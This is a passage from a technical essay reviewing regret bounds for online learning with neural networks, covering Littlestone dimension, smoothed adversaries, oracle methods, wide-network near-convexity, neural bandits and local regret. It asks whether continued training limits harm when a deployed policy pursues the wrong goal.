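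1. It shows 0.5. If the learner says yes, the adversary announces that the right answer was no, so θ must be above 0.5.
2. It shows 0.75. If the learner says no, the right answer was yes, so θ is at most 0.75.
3. It shows 0.625, and so on, always the midpoint of the thresholds that are still possible.

The learner is wrong at every step, but some threshold agrees with every announced answer. Letting the learner choose at random doesn't help much. If the adversary picks each answer by a fair coin flip, any learner is wrong half the time on average and some threshold is never wrong, so the expected regret is T/2.

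The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force. The adversary's plan can be drawn as a binary tree, with an input at each node and a branch for each answer it might announce. The class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some policy agrees with all the answers along it. The dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree that the class shatters. As *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) recounts, Nick Littlestone proved that this depth equals the smallest mistake bound any learner can guarantee in the realizable case. His algorithm refines Halving. For each possible answer, it finds the dimension of the policies that would survive if that answer were right, then predicts the answer with the larger dimension. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the surviving policies by at least one.

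Thresholds have infinite dimension. A single neuron that outputs yes when wx + b is at least zero can represent any threshold θ by setting w = 1 and b = −θ, so every class of networks that contains this neuron also has infinite dimension. Rounding the threshold to 16 bits leaves 65,536 policies and a dimension of 16. With finite precision, the dimension is therefore at most the number of bits, which for a large network is again 16 billion.

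None of this happens when the inputs are independent draws from one distribution. A learner whose threshold is the smallest input labeled yes so far then makes about 14 mistakes, on average, in a million steps. The relevant measure for independent inputs is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold gives a yes for a smaller input and a no for a larger one.

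### Margins

The binary search works only because its inputs get closer and closer to the threshold. If every input must be at least 0.001 away from it, the adversary can force only eight mistakes. In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel (2025) use such a margin to bound mistakes for networks whose neurons output only a sign. They assume that some network labels every input correctly and that every input lies at least γ from the boundary of every neuron in its first hidden layer. Their learner then makes at most about TS(d, γ)/γ² mistakes, where d is the number of input dimensions and TS(d, γ) is the largest number of points in the unit ball such that each pair is separated by some hyperplane at least γ away from all the points.

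No learner can do much better in general, because for some networks and inputs the number of mistakes is at least of order TS(d, γ). For small γ, TS(d, γ) is exponential in d, and with 1,000 input dimensions and a margin of 0.01 it is at least about 10⁵⁰⁰. But a network that forces this many mistakes must be astronomically large, because Halving makes at most 16 billion mistakes when learning a network with a billion 16-bit weights.

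Daniely and colleagues prove better bounds under stronger assumptions. If the right answer depends on only k unknown directions in the input, the bound depends on k instead of d and is about (1.5/γ)^(k+2). If every neuron in every layer keeps a margin of γ, the bound is about (ln Y)/γ^(4L+2) for Y possible answers and L layers. With a margin of 0.1 and three layers, the second bound is around 10¹⁴, far more than 16 billion. They leave open whether the exponential dependence on depth is necessary.

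The margin theorems also cover the agnostic case, in which an adversary changes some of the right answers. Regret is then about √(MT), where M is the realizable mistake bound. But the learner in these proofs is an elaborate weighted vote, and the bound doesn't apply to gradient descent. A developer also can't check the margin, because it depends on a network that nobody has found and inputs that haven't arrived. Daniely and colleagues show how to learn without knowing the margin, but this raises the mistake bound to about its fourth power.

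### Bounded norms

In an older result, *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) prove that networks with bounded weights and activation functions of limited slope can be learned online with regret of order √T. Daniely and colleagues state the bound as √(T ln d) multiplied by (BC)^(O(L)), where B limits the sum of the absolute weights into a neuron, C is the steepest slope of the activation function, and L is the number of layers. If BC is 10 and there are ten layers, the multiplier is 10¹⁰ even if the exponent is only L.

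A network with bounded norms can't change its output much between two nearly identical inputs, so no policy in the class, including the comparator, can fit the answers announced in the binary search. Bounding the norms therefore lowers regret partly by raising the comparator's loss. The learner still errs, and total harm doesn't necessarily fall.

The proof treats learning as a game and uses the minimax theorem to reverse the order of play in each round, so that the adversary commits to a distribution before the learner answers. Bounding the value of the reversed game shows that a good learner exists. However, Rakhlin and colleagues describe the argument as non-constructive, and it gives no efficient algorithm for networks.

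### Inputs that are not fully adversarial

A third condition, used in smoothed online learning, restricts the inputs. The distribution of the next input may depend on everything so far, but its density can never exceed 1/σ times that of one fixed base distribution. At σ = 1 the inputs are independent draws from the base distribution, and as σ approaches zero the adversary becomes unrestricted. If the base distribution is uniform on [0, 1] and σ is 0.01, an adversary aiming for an interval of width one millionth has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it on each try, so it cannot continue its binary search for long.

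*Smoothed Analysis of Online and Differentially Private Learning* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2020) showed that regret bounds under this condition no longer depend on the Littlestone dimension. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) extended the result to adversaries that react to the learner. In the form given by *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025), expected regret is at most √(T v ln(T/σ)), where v is the VC dimension, so giving the adversary more freedom (a smaller σ) increases the bound only through the logarithm.

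Whether real traffic is smooth depends on how often entirely new prompts become common. A single jailbreak prompt that thousands of users copy is compatible with smoothness, because the base distribution can give it some weight. But if 10,000 different prompts each make up 1% of requests for a while, the base distribution must give at least one of them a probability of 1 in 10,000 or less, so 1/σ is at least 100. If the number of such prompts grows in proportion to T, 1/σ also grows with T.

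### Why low regret requires global optimization

The theorems so far give little information about computing time, and achieving low regret can take a great deal of it. Suppose an adversary shows the learner the same loss function f at every step. If average regret falls below 0.01, the average of f(wₜ) is within 0.01 of the minimum of f, so f(wₜ) is that close for at least one t. An algorithm with low regret on every sequence therefore finds near-global minima of arbitrary functions. Hazan, Singh and Zhang (2017), in *Efficient Regret Minimization in Non-Convex Games*, point out that this is NP-hard in general. They also sketch a function whose slope is the same everywhere except in one small hidden valley. Any method that uses only values and gradients needs a number of evaluations exponential in the dimension to find the valley.

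Trained networks may be much easier than that, so theorists also ask whether online learning would be fast if the learner had an oracle that solved the offline problem instantly. Hazan and Koren's oracle returns the policy with the lowest loss on any weighted list of past steps. With it, an offline learner needs only about ln N independent examples. Hazan and Koren proved that an online learner with the same oracle still needs total time of about √N to bring its average regret below a small constant. For the billion-weight network, √N has 2.4 billion digits.

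The proof places the best policy at the single peak of a function on the corners of a high-dimensional cube. The oracle can answer every request correctly by inspecting only the corners next to those the learner has already named, so each answer gives very little information about where the peak is. Extending the same construction to the cube's interior shows that losses with a bounded slope in n dimensions can require time of about 2^(n/2). This is a worst case over classes of policies, and the classes that networks form may be easier. But it rules out a general argument that if developers can train a network well offline, they can also keep its regret low online.

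### Adding noise to the past

The obvious way to use an oracle, following whichever policy has done best so far, can lose about twice as much as either policy alone. Suppose there are two policies, and the first step gives A a loss of 0.5 and B a loss of 0. On every later step, the current leader has a loss of 1 and the other policy has a loss of 0, so the lead changes each time. After 1,000 steps, the learner has lost about 1,000 and each policy about 500.

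Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds random noise so that an adversary can't predict which weights will lead and exploit them. *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan, 2018) extended the algorithm to non-convex losses. At each step, the learner draws a random vector z and uses an optimization oracle to find the weights w that minimize the sum of all past losses minus z·w.

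The proof is short for a single weight. Suppose the weight has a range of width D, no loss has a slope above G, and the noise z is exponentially distributed with mean 1/η. Raising z pushes the minimizer up. Raising it by 2G outweighs the effect of any one new loss, so the minimizer then lies at or above its earlier position, with or without the new loss. Since all positions lie within D of each other, one more loss can move the minimizer by at most 2ηGD, averaged over z. Each step therefore adds at most 2ηG²D to regret, and the noise adds D/η. The best η gives a regret of at most 2√2·DG√T.

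This bound matches the convex rate up to a constant factor, without requiring convexity. In the rectifier example, gradient descent never changed its parameters and had a total loss of 10,000 over 10,000 steps. This learner's expected regret there would be at most about 1,130.

Agarwal and colleagues prove a regret bound of T^(2/3) times an unspecified polynomial in the number of weights n, so the bound gets worse as the network grows. *Online Non-Convex Learning* (Suggala and Netrapalli, 2019) improves this to n^(3/2)√T, up to constants. Neither result contradicts Hazan and Koren's lower bound, because the oracle in that lower bound doesn't accept the added term z·w. Agarwal and colleagues consider the term a moderate extension of the oracle. That is fair for an abstract oracle, but it gives little indication of how hard the problem is for a real optimizer.

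Suggala and Netrapalli also prove that no deterministic algorithm has vanishing average regret when losses are not convex. An adversary can compute a deterministic learner's next weight and center a narrow spike of loss there. If a single weight ranges from 0 to 1 and each spike is a triangle of height 1 and width 0.1, the learner loses 1 every round, while some fixed weight loses at most 0.05 per round on average.

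For smoothed inputs, the noise can be much milder. *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries* (2022) gave oracle methods whose regret grows more slowly than T, and *On the Performance of Empirical Risk Minimization with Smoothed Data* (2024) showed that following the leader without noise is enough if some policy in the class fits the answers. In *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026) removed both remaining restrictions, so the learner doesn't have to know the base distribution and no policy has to fit the answers. Their learner adds one random term of ordinary size for each past input, calls the oracle once per step, and has a regret of about v√(T/σ).

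For a network with 10⁹ weights, a VC dimension of 10⁹ (probably an underestimate for a deep network) and σ = 0.01, the bounds compare as follows. The two oracle rows leave out constants and logarithms, and the last assumes that moving one weight across its full range changes the loss by at most 1.

| Method | Regret bound | Average falls below 1 after | What it must compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | √((T/2) ln N) | 5.5 × 10⁹ steps | a weight for every policy |
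| Smoothed inputs, no oracle | √(T v ln(T/σ)) | 3 × 10¹⁰ steps | weights for a vast set of policies |
| Voitovych and colleagues | v√(T/σ) | 10²⁰ steps | one global minimum per step |
| Suggala and Netrapalli | n^(3/2)√T | 10²⁷ steps | one global minimum per step |

### Gradient descent as the oracle

Suggala and Netrapalli argue that assuming an oracle is reasonable because stochastic gradient descent seems to find approximate global minima fairly quickly, even for deep networks. Voitovych and colleagues say much the same. Developers do routinely train large networks to a low loss on a fixed dataset, but the oracle in these proofs has to do considerably more than that.

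The oracle solves the whole problem again at every step. Continued training usually takes a small step from the current weights using the newest data, and its result depends on the starting weights. With the stuck rectifier, an oracle would find a good positive weight as soon as it had enough data, while gradient descent would never change the weight.

The oracle must also be very accurate. In Suggala and Netrapalli's theorem, the oracle's error on the summed loss is added in full to the average regret. To keep that contribution below 0.01 after a million steps, the oracle must be within 0.01 of the global minimum of a sum of a million losses, an accuracy of 10⁻⁸ per loss. Nobody can verify this for a large network unless the loss is almost exactly zero.

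Finally, the random noise in ordinary training differs from the noise the proof requires. The theorem's best setting gives each component of z a mean of about √(nT) times the steepest slope of the loss. Whenever a component exceeds the combined slope of all the losses so far, the minimizer pushes the corresponding weight to the top of its range. With 10⁹ weights and a planned 10¹² steps, at least half of the weights would stay at the top of their range for the first 20 billion steps, and the network would be useless. Developers don't add this noise. If they did, the theorem would still hold, because its bound is above the worst possible regret throughout the run.

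### The "best learnable model"

Christiano anticipated some of this and responded by comparing the learner with the best learnable model. Whether this helps depends on what "learnable" means.

If the best learnable model is defined as whatever training finds, the regret bound guarantees nothing about the learner's loss. The learner is then its own comparator, so its regret is zero whatever it does. The stuck rectifier would count as a complete success, because the comparator would have the same high loss.

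A more useful definition would be the best policy that gradient descent could find under favorable conditions, for instance by training from scratch on the whole sequence in hindsight. A bound on regret against that policy would be worth having. But the learner starts from weights that earlier data have shaped, and a policy that is easy to find from one starting point can be hard to find from another. The earlier system that chooses between a good and a bad action, and sees only the loss of its choice, is an example. With exact gradients and a step size of 0.1, it gets from even odds to a 90% chance of choosing the good action in about 130 steps. If it starts out nearly certain of the bad action, it needs about 220,000 steps just to reach even odds.

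Christiano requires an alignment scheme to explain why the aligned model is not much harder to find than the unaligned one. If a scheme did explain this, much of the difficulty would go away. But using that explanation to argue that continued training limits harm assumes what a regret bound was supposed to establish. The explanation also only compares how hard the two models are to find. Both could take a long time to find after the inputs change, and all the harm done in the meantime would count.

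The reply could perhaps be made precise by using Hedge and giving each policy a starting weight equal to the probability that training from scratch would find it. If training finds an aligned policy once in a thousand runs, Hedge's regret bound against that policy would be no larger than its bound for picking the best of 1,000 policies. Regret after a million steps would be at most about 1,860, however many parameters the network has. This would give "learnable" a definite meaning while keeping the bound modest. However, the bound relies on Hedge tracking every policy and shifting weight among them as losses come in. Gradient descent makes local changes to a single set of parameters, and no known theorem shows that it does as well.

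## Proofs for very wide networks

Ordinary gradient descent has a regret bound for neural networks if the network is very wide and its weights stay close to their starting values. Near those values, the output is almost a linear function of the weights, so a loss that is convex in the output is almost convex in the weights. The regret proof for convex losses then still works, with a small extra error at each step.

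### Why width makes a network nearly linear

Suppose a network has one hidden layer of m units, and its output is the sum of the units' outputs, each with a plus or minus sign, divided by √m. Training shifts the input of every unit by δ, in whichever direction raises the network's output. If the activation function has a slope of 1 at the original inputs, the network's output rises by about √m·δ. If that slope changes at a rate of at most 1, the output deviates from a straight line by at most √m·δ²/2. Raising the output by 1 requires a δ of about 1/√m, so the deviation is at most about 1/(2√m), which is 0.05 for 100 units and 0.0005 for a million.

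Dividing by √m matters as much as the width. If the network divided by m instead, every unit would have to shift by about 1 to raise the output by 1, and the deviation could be as large as 0.5 at any width. In *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control*, Chen, Minasyan and colleagues (2022) chose √m because it gave the best bound in their analysis.

### Near-convexity

Chen and colleagues call a loss ε-nearly convex on a set of weights if, for any two points w and u in the set,

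ℓ(u) ≥ ℓ(w) + ∇ℓ(w)·(u − w) − ε.

The loss may dip below its tangents, but by no more than ε. In the convex regret proof, the one line that used convexity becomes

ℓₜ(wₜ) − ℓₜ(u) ≤ gₜ·(wₜ − u) + ε,

and nothing else changes. Adding up over T steps gives

Regret(u) ≤ (convex bound) + εT.

The same argument works for any algorithm with a regret bound for convex losses. Chen and colleagues mention Adam as an example, although the proof of Adam's bound was wrong.

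Because εT grows in proportion to T, the bound on average regret never falls below ε. If ε is 0.01 and each harmful action adds 1 to the loss, the bound allows 10,000 more harmful actions per million than the comparator takes, however long the system has been learning. For the rectifier that never changed its weight, ε would have to be at least 1, which is the largest possible loss in that example, so the bound would hold whatever the learner did.

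### Two layers

For a network with one hidden layer, the size of ε follows from the width. Suppose the weights stay within a distance R of their starting values. Let C limit both the slope of the activation function and the rate at which that slope changes, and let L limit the slope of the loss as a function of the output. Any two sets of weights in the neighborhood are at most 2R apart, so the output deviates from its linear approximation by at most 2CR²/√m. The loss can magnify this by a factor of L, which gives ε = 2CLR²/√m. With online gradient descent as the algorithm, the bound is

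Regret ≤ 3CLR√T + 2CLR²T/√m.

With C = L = 1, the width and the number of steps that bring each term down to an average of 0.01 are:

| Radius R | Width needed | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 90,000 |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁸ | 9 × 10⁶ |
| 100 | 4 × 10¹² | 9 × 10⁸ |

Doubling the radius requires sixteen times the width. At R = 10, a network that takes 1,000 numbers as input would need 400 billion weights in its hidden layer. Each unit's weight vector would start with a length of about 32 and change by about 0.0005. The output could still change by as much as 10, because these small changes can add up across hundreds of millions of units.

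Developers also have to choose the width before they know how long the system will run. At any fixed width, the bound on total regret eventually grows in proportion to T. The bound is sublinear only if developers use wider networks for longer planned deployments.

### Deep networks

A small neighborhood around random weights might contain only useless networks, so Chen and colleagues measure how much the networks in it can do. The interpolation dimension of a class of networks, written k here (unrelated to latency), is the largest number such that, for any k inputs at least γ apart and any target outputs between −1 and 1, some network in the class fits those outputs.

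The VC dimension, by contrast, is the largest k for which *some* set of k inputs allows every pattern of answers. Linear classifiers with many input dimensions have a high VC dimension, but their interpolation dimension is only 2, because three inputs may lie on a line, and no linear classifier can label them yes, no, yes in order.

For a network with H hidden layers of width m and a single output, the theorem bounds regret, up to constants and logarithms of m, by

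k³LH√T/γ + k⁴LH^(5/2)T/(γ^(4/3)m^(1/6)).

The term containing m is again a sum of T near-convexity errors. It shrinks so slowly with width that cutting the average error from 0.1 to 0.01 requires a network a million times wider.

The theorem also requires a minimum width of order p^(3/2)(k²⁴H¹² log⁸ m + 1)^(3/2)/γ⁸ for inputs with p dimensions. With k = 10, the k²⁴ term alone contributes a factor of 10³⁶ to the width, so each hidden layer would have at least 10⁷² weights. The layers of large language models are thousands or tens of thousands of units wide, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them. It doesn't show that real networks are too narrow, because the widths it requires are sufficient for the proof and may be far more than necessary.

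Even with unlimited width, the bound is informative only when k is small. The theorem guarantees only that the comparator class can fit k of the T inputs. Setting k to T would make the k³√T term grow as T^3.5, far above the worst possible regret, which grows only as T. Ignoring the other factors, k³√T stays below T only while k is below T^(1/6). For a million steps that limit is 10, so when the bound is informative, the theorem guarantees a fit to fewer than ten inputs. The class may well contain a policy that does well on many more, since real inputs have structure, but showing that would take a different argument.

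What the theorem does offer is a bound for an algorithm that developers could run. Suppose the task is to learn an unknown yes-or-no function of ten bits. There are 1,024 possible inputs and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible functions. Hedge, with one weight per function, would have regret of about √(1,024·T) but could never be run. Gradient descent on a network with k = 1,024 has a bound that grows as √T times a polynomial in k, and its running time is also polynomial in k. (Chen and colleagues point out that a learner could also do this efficiently by keeping a separate estimate for each of the 1,024 inputs.)

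They then apply the theorem to control problems with known linear dynamics, where each of the T steps is an episode of K actions. Their network chooses actions based on past disturbances to the system rather than the system's state, so its actions never change its inputs. For these problems, the minimum width contains a factor of K⁴⁶.

### A neighborhood that can fit anything

In *Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression*, Deb, Zuo and colleagues (2023) claim a much better rate for a network that predicts outcomes between 0 and 1. They let the weights move by a distance of order √T and add small random noise to the network's output. They argue that, with this noise, each step's loss has a single minimum and rises quadratically around it. They conclude that regret grows only as ln T, as it does in the guessing game.

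This can't be true as generally as stated. Suppose the inputs are all at right angles to one another, which the paper's conditions allow, and a fair coin sets each outcome to 0 or 1. The loss is half the squared error, so no learner can have an expected loss below 1/8 per step. But the paper also proves that some network in this larger neighborhood fits any T outcomes almost perfectly, so the comparator's loss is close to zero. Expected regret is then at least about T/8, or 125,000 after a million steps.

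The proof needs curvature that stays the same at every width, and the error seems to lie there. Averaged over the noise, the perturbed loss is the original loss plus a penalty proportional to ‖w − w₁‖²/√m, where w₁ is the starting point. In directions that don't affect the output, this penalty is the only source of curvature, and it vanishes as the network gets wider.

The ordinary convex bound, DG√T, is of order T when the diameter D is of order √T, so it no longer guarantees that average regret goes to zero. No learner can have low regret on every sequence against a class that can fit every sequence, because that would require low total loss on every sequence. A guarantee of low regret on arbitrary sequences therefore needs a comparator class that cannot fit some of them.

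### Learning from the outcome of one action

Several theorems cover wide networks in contextual bandit problems. In each round, the learner sees K possible actions, each with its own description, chooses one, and observes only the outcome of that choice. The theorems assume that a fixed, unknown function of the description determines the average outcome. This assumption fails if an action is harmless one month and harmful the next while its description stays the same.

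The NeuralUCB algorithm, from *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (2019), estimates the reward of every action, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and takes the action with the highest total. Its regret bound is about d̃√T, where d̃ is the "effective dimension" of the descriptions. To define it, take the gradient of the network's output at the starting weights for every description. The inner product of two gradients measures how much an update on one description changes the prediction for the other, and the table of all these products is called the neural tangent kernel matrix, Q. With the algorithm's regularization constant set to 1,

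d̃ = ln det(I + Q) / ln(1 + TK).

If every description is the same and its gradient has length 1, d̃ is 1. If all the gradients have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so the learner can't generalize from one description to another, d̃ grows almost in proportion to T. For 100,000 rounds with ten actions each, d̃ is about 50,000. The regret bound is then about 16 million, although regret can't exceed 100,000 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

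Deb and colleagues prove that an adversary who fixes the descriptions and rewards in advance can always make the bounds for NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, which chooses actions by random sampling, grow at least as fast as T. This result concerns only the bounds, and the algorithms may do better. On easier inputs, where the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix fall off quickly, d̃ grows only logarithmically and the bound remains useful.

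*Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes a partial fix for older regret bounds, which have the form Γ√T and can grow faster than T. Γ is a complexity term determined by the kernel. Kassraie and Krause proved a bound of √(ΓT) for a modified algorithm with ReLU networks. If Γ grew as T^0.9, the older bound would grow as T^1.4 and the newer one as T^0.95. The newer bound would then be sublinear, but, ignoring constants, it would still allow an average regret of 0.5 after a million rounds and would fall to 0.01 only after 10⁴⁰ rounds.

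Another approach, due to Foster and Rakhlin, turns any online prediction method into a bandit algorithm. The learner predicts the loss of each action and chooses actions with higher predicted losses less often. Its regret is of order √(KTR), where R is the regret of the predictions. If R is √T, as the near-convexity proof gives for a neighborhood of fixed size, regret with ten actions is about 100,000 after a million rounds. Deb and colleagues report the better rate √(KT), ignoring logarithms, but they derive it from the ln T bound that the coin-flip example contradicts.

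The new algorithms nevertheless had lower total regret than NeuralUCB, NeuralTS and two other methods in experiments on six classification datasets. Every 500 rounds, the experimenters raised the share of examples from whichever class the learner was getting wrong most often. The networks had only 100 hidden units and ran without the added noise, so these results are evidence for the method of choosing actions but not for the theorem.

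### Networks that leave the neighborhood

Chen and colleagues' algorithm projects the weights back whenever they leave the neighborhood. *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints* (Chen, Wang and Kolar, 2020) uses the same step in its no-regret analysis of two-layer rectifier networks. Ordinary training doesn't include this step, and once the weights have moved too far, the linear approximation may be poor and the bound no longer applies.

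Networks trained from scratch generally move that far. While a network stays nearly linear, the gradients that make up its kernel hardly change, so it behaves like a linear model on fixed random features. In practice, the hidden layers of a deep network change a great deal during training. For example, units in an image network start with random weights and come to respond to edges and textures. Researchers call this feature learning and usually consider it a major reason deep networks outperform linear models on fixed features. A comparator that can't learn features may therefore have a high loss.

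How far training has to move the weights depends on where they start. In the network with two weights and output ab, if both weights start at 0.1 and have to reach 1 to give the right output, the output rises by 0.99, but the linear approximation at the start gives a rise of only 0.18. If both weights start at 1 and the output has to rise to 1.1, the linear approximation accounts for nearly 98% of the change.

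Balduzzi and colleagues take a new linear approximation at every step, so they can allow the weights to move any distance. In a rectifier network, each approximation fixes which rectifiers are on for the current input. Their comparator can therefore use only the on-off patterns encountered during training, and it improves when training reaches a better pattern.

They also recorded how these patterns changed in their two small image networks. RMSProp, an optimizer related to Adam, changed the patterns far more than plain gradient descent did, and it reached a much lower loss on the reconstruction task. The link between pattern changes and loss is uncertain, because Adam did best on that task but changed the patterns less than RMSProp, and all three optimizers did equally well on the photograph task.

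After training, they computed the best fixed weights for the recorded approximations, one layer or one neuron at a time, and regret still grew as √N in both cases. Since √N is the worst-case rate, they suggest that the landscape acted somewhat like an adversary. Training kept finding better approximations, which improved the comparator, and the network had to keep improving to match it.

### Whether fine-tuning stays close

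A deployed system starts from pretrained weights that already produce roughly the right output on most inputs, so continued training might need to change them only slightly, as in the two-weight example that started at 1. Recent papers on fine-tuning language models often assume this. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) states that networks have been observed to stay in the nearly linear regime during continued fine-tuning. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) notes that the proofs cover infinitely wide networks with random starting weights, and cites earlier experiments as support for near-linearity in pretrained language models. Both papers use near-linearity as a premise for other results.

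*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier work for assuming that fine-tuning is nearly linear without measuring it. The paper cites experiments by Malladi and others in which fine-tuning was not always close to linear. Malladi and others found that it could be under certain conditions, and that a meaningful prompt was critical.

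Rahimi Afzal and colleagues therefore add a penalty of (λ/2)‖w − w₀‖² to the training loss, where w₀ is the pretrained model's weights. For squared error on a fixed dataset, they prove that the weights stay within 2SE/λ of w₀. S is an upper limit on how fast the outputs change with the weights, and E is the size of the pretrained model's error on the new data. With S = 1, E = 10 and λ = 0.1, the weights stay within 200 of w₀ however long training lasts. Without the penalty, the limit they prove grows in proportion to training time.

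Even with the penalty, their bound on the gap between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation grows with training time, so the penalty doesn't solve the problem for a system that never stops training. They also assume a fixed dataset, whereas a deployed system keeps receiving new inputs, and the errors on those inputs keep moving the weights in new directions.

These studies test whether the linear approximation is accurate for the weights that training reaches. A regret proof also needs the approximation to be accurate at the comparator's weights, which training may never reach, because the near-convexity inequality compares the learner's weights with the comparator's. Developers could make the output exactly linear by training only a final layer on frozen features, but then the comparator has to use those features too.

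Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note that too strong a penalty can hurt performance on the new task. A stronger penalty makes ε smaller but also excludes any comparator far from the pretrained model. If the pretrained model pursues the wrong goal on new inputs, the regret bound limits harm only when some policy close to it pursues the right one. Neither the regret theorems nor the fine-tuning studies show how often such a policy exists.

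## Local regret: proofs that gradients become small

On a fixed smooth loss, gradient descent finds weights at which the gradient is small, even if the loss is not convex and the network is not very wide. Getting the squared gradient norm below ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps. Hazan and colleagues extended this result to losses that change at every step. Because low regret on arbitrary losses requires global optimization, they replaced regret with a quantity they called local regret, which ordinary gradient steps can keep small. Their theorem covers non-convex losses and bounds the computing time, but it limits the size of the gradients rather than the losses.

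### What local regret measures

Write θₜ for the weights at step t, since w now stands for a number of steps. The first ingredient is the average of the last w losses,

Fₜ(θ) = (1/w)(ℓₜ(θ) + ℓₜ₋₁(θ) + … + ℓₜ₋w₊₁(θ)),

where losses before the first step count as zero.

The second ingredient is the projected gradient, which is needed when the weights have limits. If the loss is θ and θ must lie between −1 and 1, the slope is 1 everywhere, even at the best weight, −1. To get the projected gradient, take a gradient step of size η, project the result back into the allowed set, and divide the change in the weights by η:

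(θ − Π[θ − η∇F(θ)])/η,

where Π is the projection. In the example with η = 0.5, it is 1 at θ = 0, 0.2 at θ = −0.9 and 0 at θ = −1. Wherever the limits don't interfere with the step, it equals the ordinary gradient.

The w-local regret after T steps is the sum, over all steps, of the squared length of the projected gradient of Fₜ at θₜ. Unlike standard regret, it involves no comparator. If it is zero, the weights at every step were a stationary point of the recent average loss, but the loss there may still be high.

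The averaging is necessary because an adversary can otherwise keep the gradients large. Suppose a fair coin decides at each step whether the loss is θ or −θ. The learner must choose its weight before the flip, so on average, at least half the time, the weight can still move in the direction that lowers the loss. With w = 1, local regret therefore grows in proportion to T whatever the learner does. Averaging over a longer window lets opposing losses cancel.

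### The algorithm and its bound

Hazan and colleagues assume that every loss lies between −M and M, that its slope is at most L, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most β. The last condition excludes networks with rectifiers. In the earlier example with one rectifier, the slope of the loss jumps from 0 to −2 when the weight passes zero. Networks with smooth activation functions can meet all three conditions if their weights are bounded.

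Their algorithm, time-smoothed online gradient descent, does the following at each step t:

1. It acts with the weights θₜ and observes the loss ℓₜ.
2. It forms the average Fₜ of the last w losses.
3. It takes gradient steps on Fₜ until the projected gradient is no longer than δ/w, where δ is a tolerance that the developer chooses.
4. It uses the resulting weights as θₜ₊₁.

The proof of the bound is short. When the algorithm settles on θₜ, the projected gradient of Fₜ₋₁ there is at most δ/w. The next average, Fₜ, differs from Fₜ₋₁ only in that one new loss replaces the oldest one. Each has a slope of at most L and a share of 1/w, so the replacement changes the gradient by at most 2L/w. The projected gradient of Fₜ at θₜ is then at most (δ + 2L)/w. Squaring this and adding up over T steps gives

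local regret ≤ (δ + 2L)²T/w².

With L = δ = 1, w = 100 and T = 1,000,000, the norm of the projected gradient is at most 0.03, so its square is at most 0.0009 and local regret is at most 900.

No algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. The proof uses an adversary that plays losses in pairs for w steps. A coin flip decides whether the first loss in each pair is θ or −θ, and the second loss is its opposite. The adversary then plays zero loss for w steps and starts again. At the first step of each pair, all earlier pairs in the window have canceled, so the average loss has slope 1/w or −1/w, and the learner couldn't predict which. This forces an expected local regret of about T/(8w²), which is 12.5 in the example.

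At a fixed window size, the bound still grows in proportion to T. To make local regret sublinear, developers have to use longer windows for longer deployments. With w = 1,000, the bound after a million steps falls from 900 to 9. But after the inputs change, the new losses take 500 steps to fill half of the window.

The number of gradient steps is also limited. Each step lowers Fₜ by at least (η − βη²/2)δ²/w², and each new loss can raise the average by at most 2M/w. Since the average can't fall below −M, the total rise limits the number of steps. With M = β = η = 1 and the other values as before, a gradient step lowers the average by at least 0.00005 and a new loss raises it by at most 0.02, so the algorithm needs up to about 400 steps per decision, or 4 × 10⁸ in all. Each step requires the gradients of 100 losses. A developer who makes one update per request does a tiny fraction of this computation,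 and the bound doesn't apply to such training.

### Small gradients with a lot of harm

The earlier system that chooses between a good and a bad action has a single weight θ, equal to the bad action's score minus the good one's. Its loss is its probability of doing harm, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), the sigmoid of θ. This loss function is the same at every step and meets all of the theorem's conditions.

At θ = 20, the policy's probability of a harmless action is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so it takes about a million harmful actions in a million steps. The slope of the loss, p(1 − p), is also about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Summing the squared slopes over those steps gives a local regret of about 4 × 10⁻¹², far below the theorem's bound of 900.

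A policy at θ = −20 has the same slope and therefore the same local regret. It would take an average of 0.002 harmful actions in a million steps.

Time-smoothed gradient descent never moves the policy from θ = 20, because the slope there is already far below the tolerance δ/w = 0.01. The algorithm changes θ only while it is between about −4.6 and 4.6. A policy that starts at θ = 4 ends up doing harm about 1% of the time, while one that starts at θ = 5 stays there and does harm 99.3% of the time. With the same window, the algorithm would leave θ = 20 only if developers set δ below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The bound on the number of gradient steps grows as 1/δ², so it would rise to about 10²².

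Plain gradient descent has no tolerance and eventually leaves. With a step size of 1, it needs about 4.9 × 10⁸ steps to reach even odds, and if it takes one step per decision, nearly all of those decisions are harmful. The number of steps grows exponentially with the starting weight, to about 10¹³ from θ = 30.

Earlier training could easily leave a policy in this position if the harmful action was correct on the old inputs. The more thoroughly the policy learned that action, the smaller the gradient is when the inputs change, and the lower the policy's local regret.

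### When the losses keep changing

Local regret can be small while dynamic regret is large, even when every loss is convex. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (Hallak, 2026) gives an example in which the loss alternates between −θ and θ, with θ between −1 and 1. If the window length w is even, the losses in every full window cancel, so the average loss is zero everywhere and every weight is a stationary point. With w = 100, a learner that stays at θ = 0 has a local regret of 0.005 after a million steps, all of it from the first 100. The best weight at each step has a loss of −1, so the learner's dynamic regret is 1,000,000.

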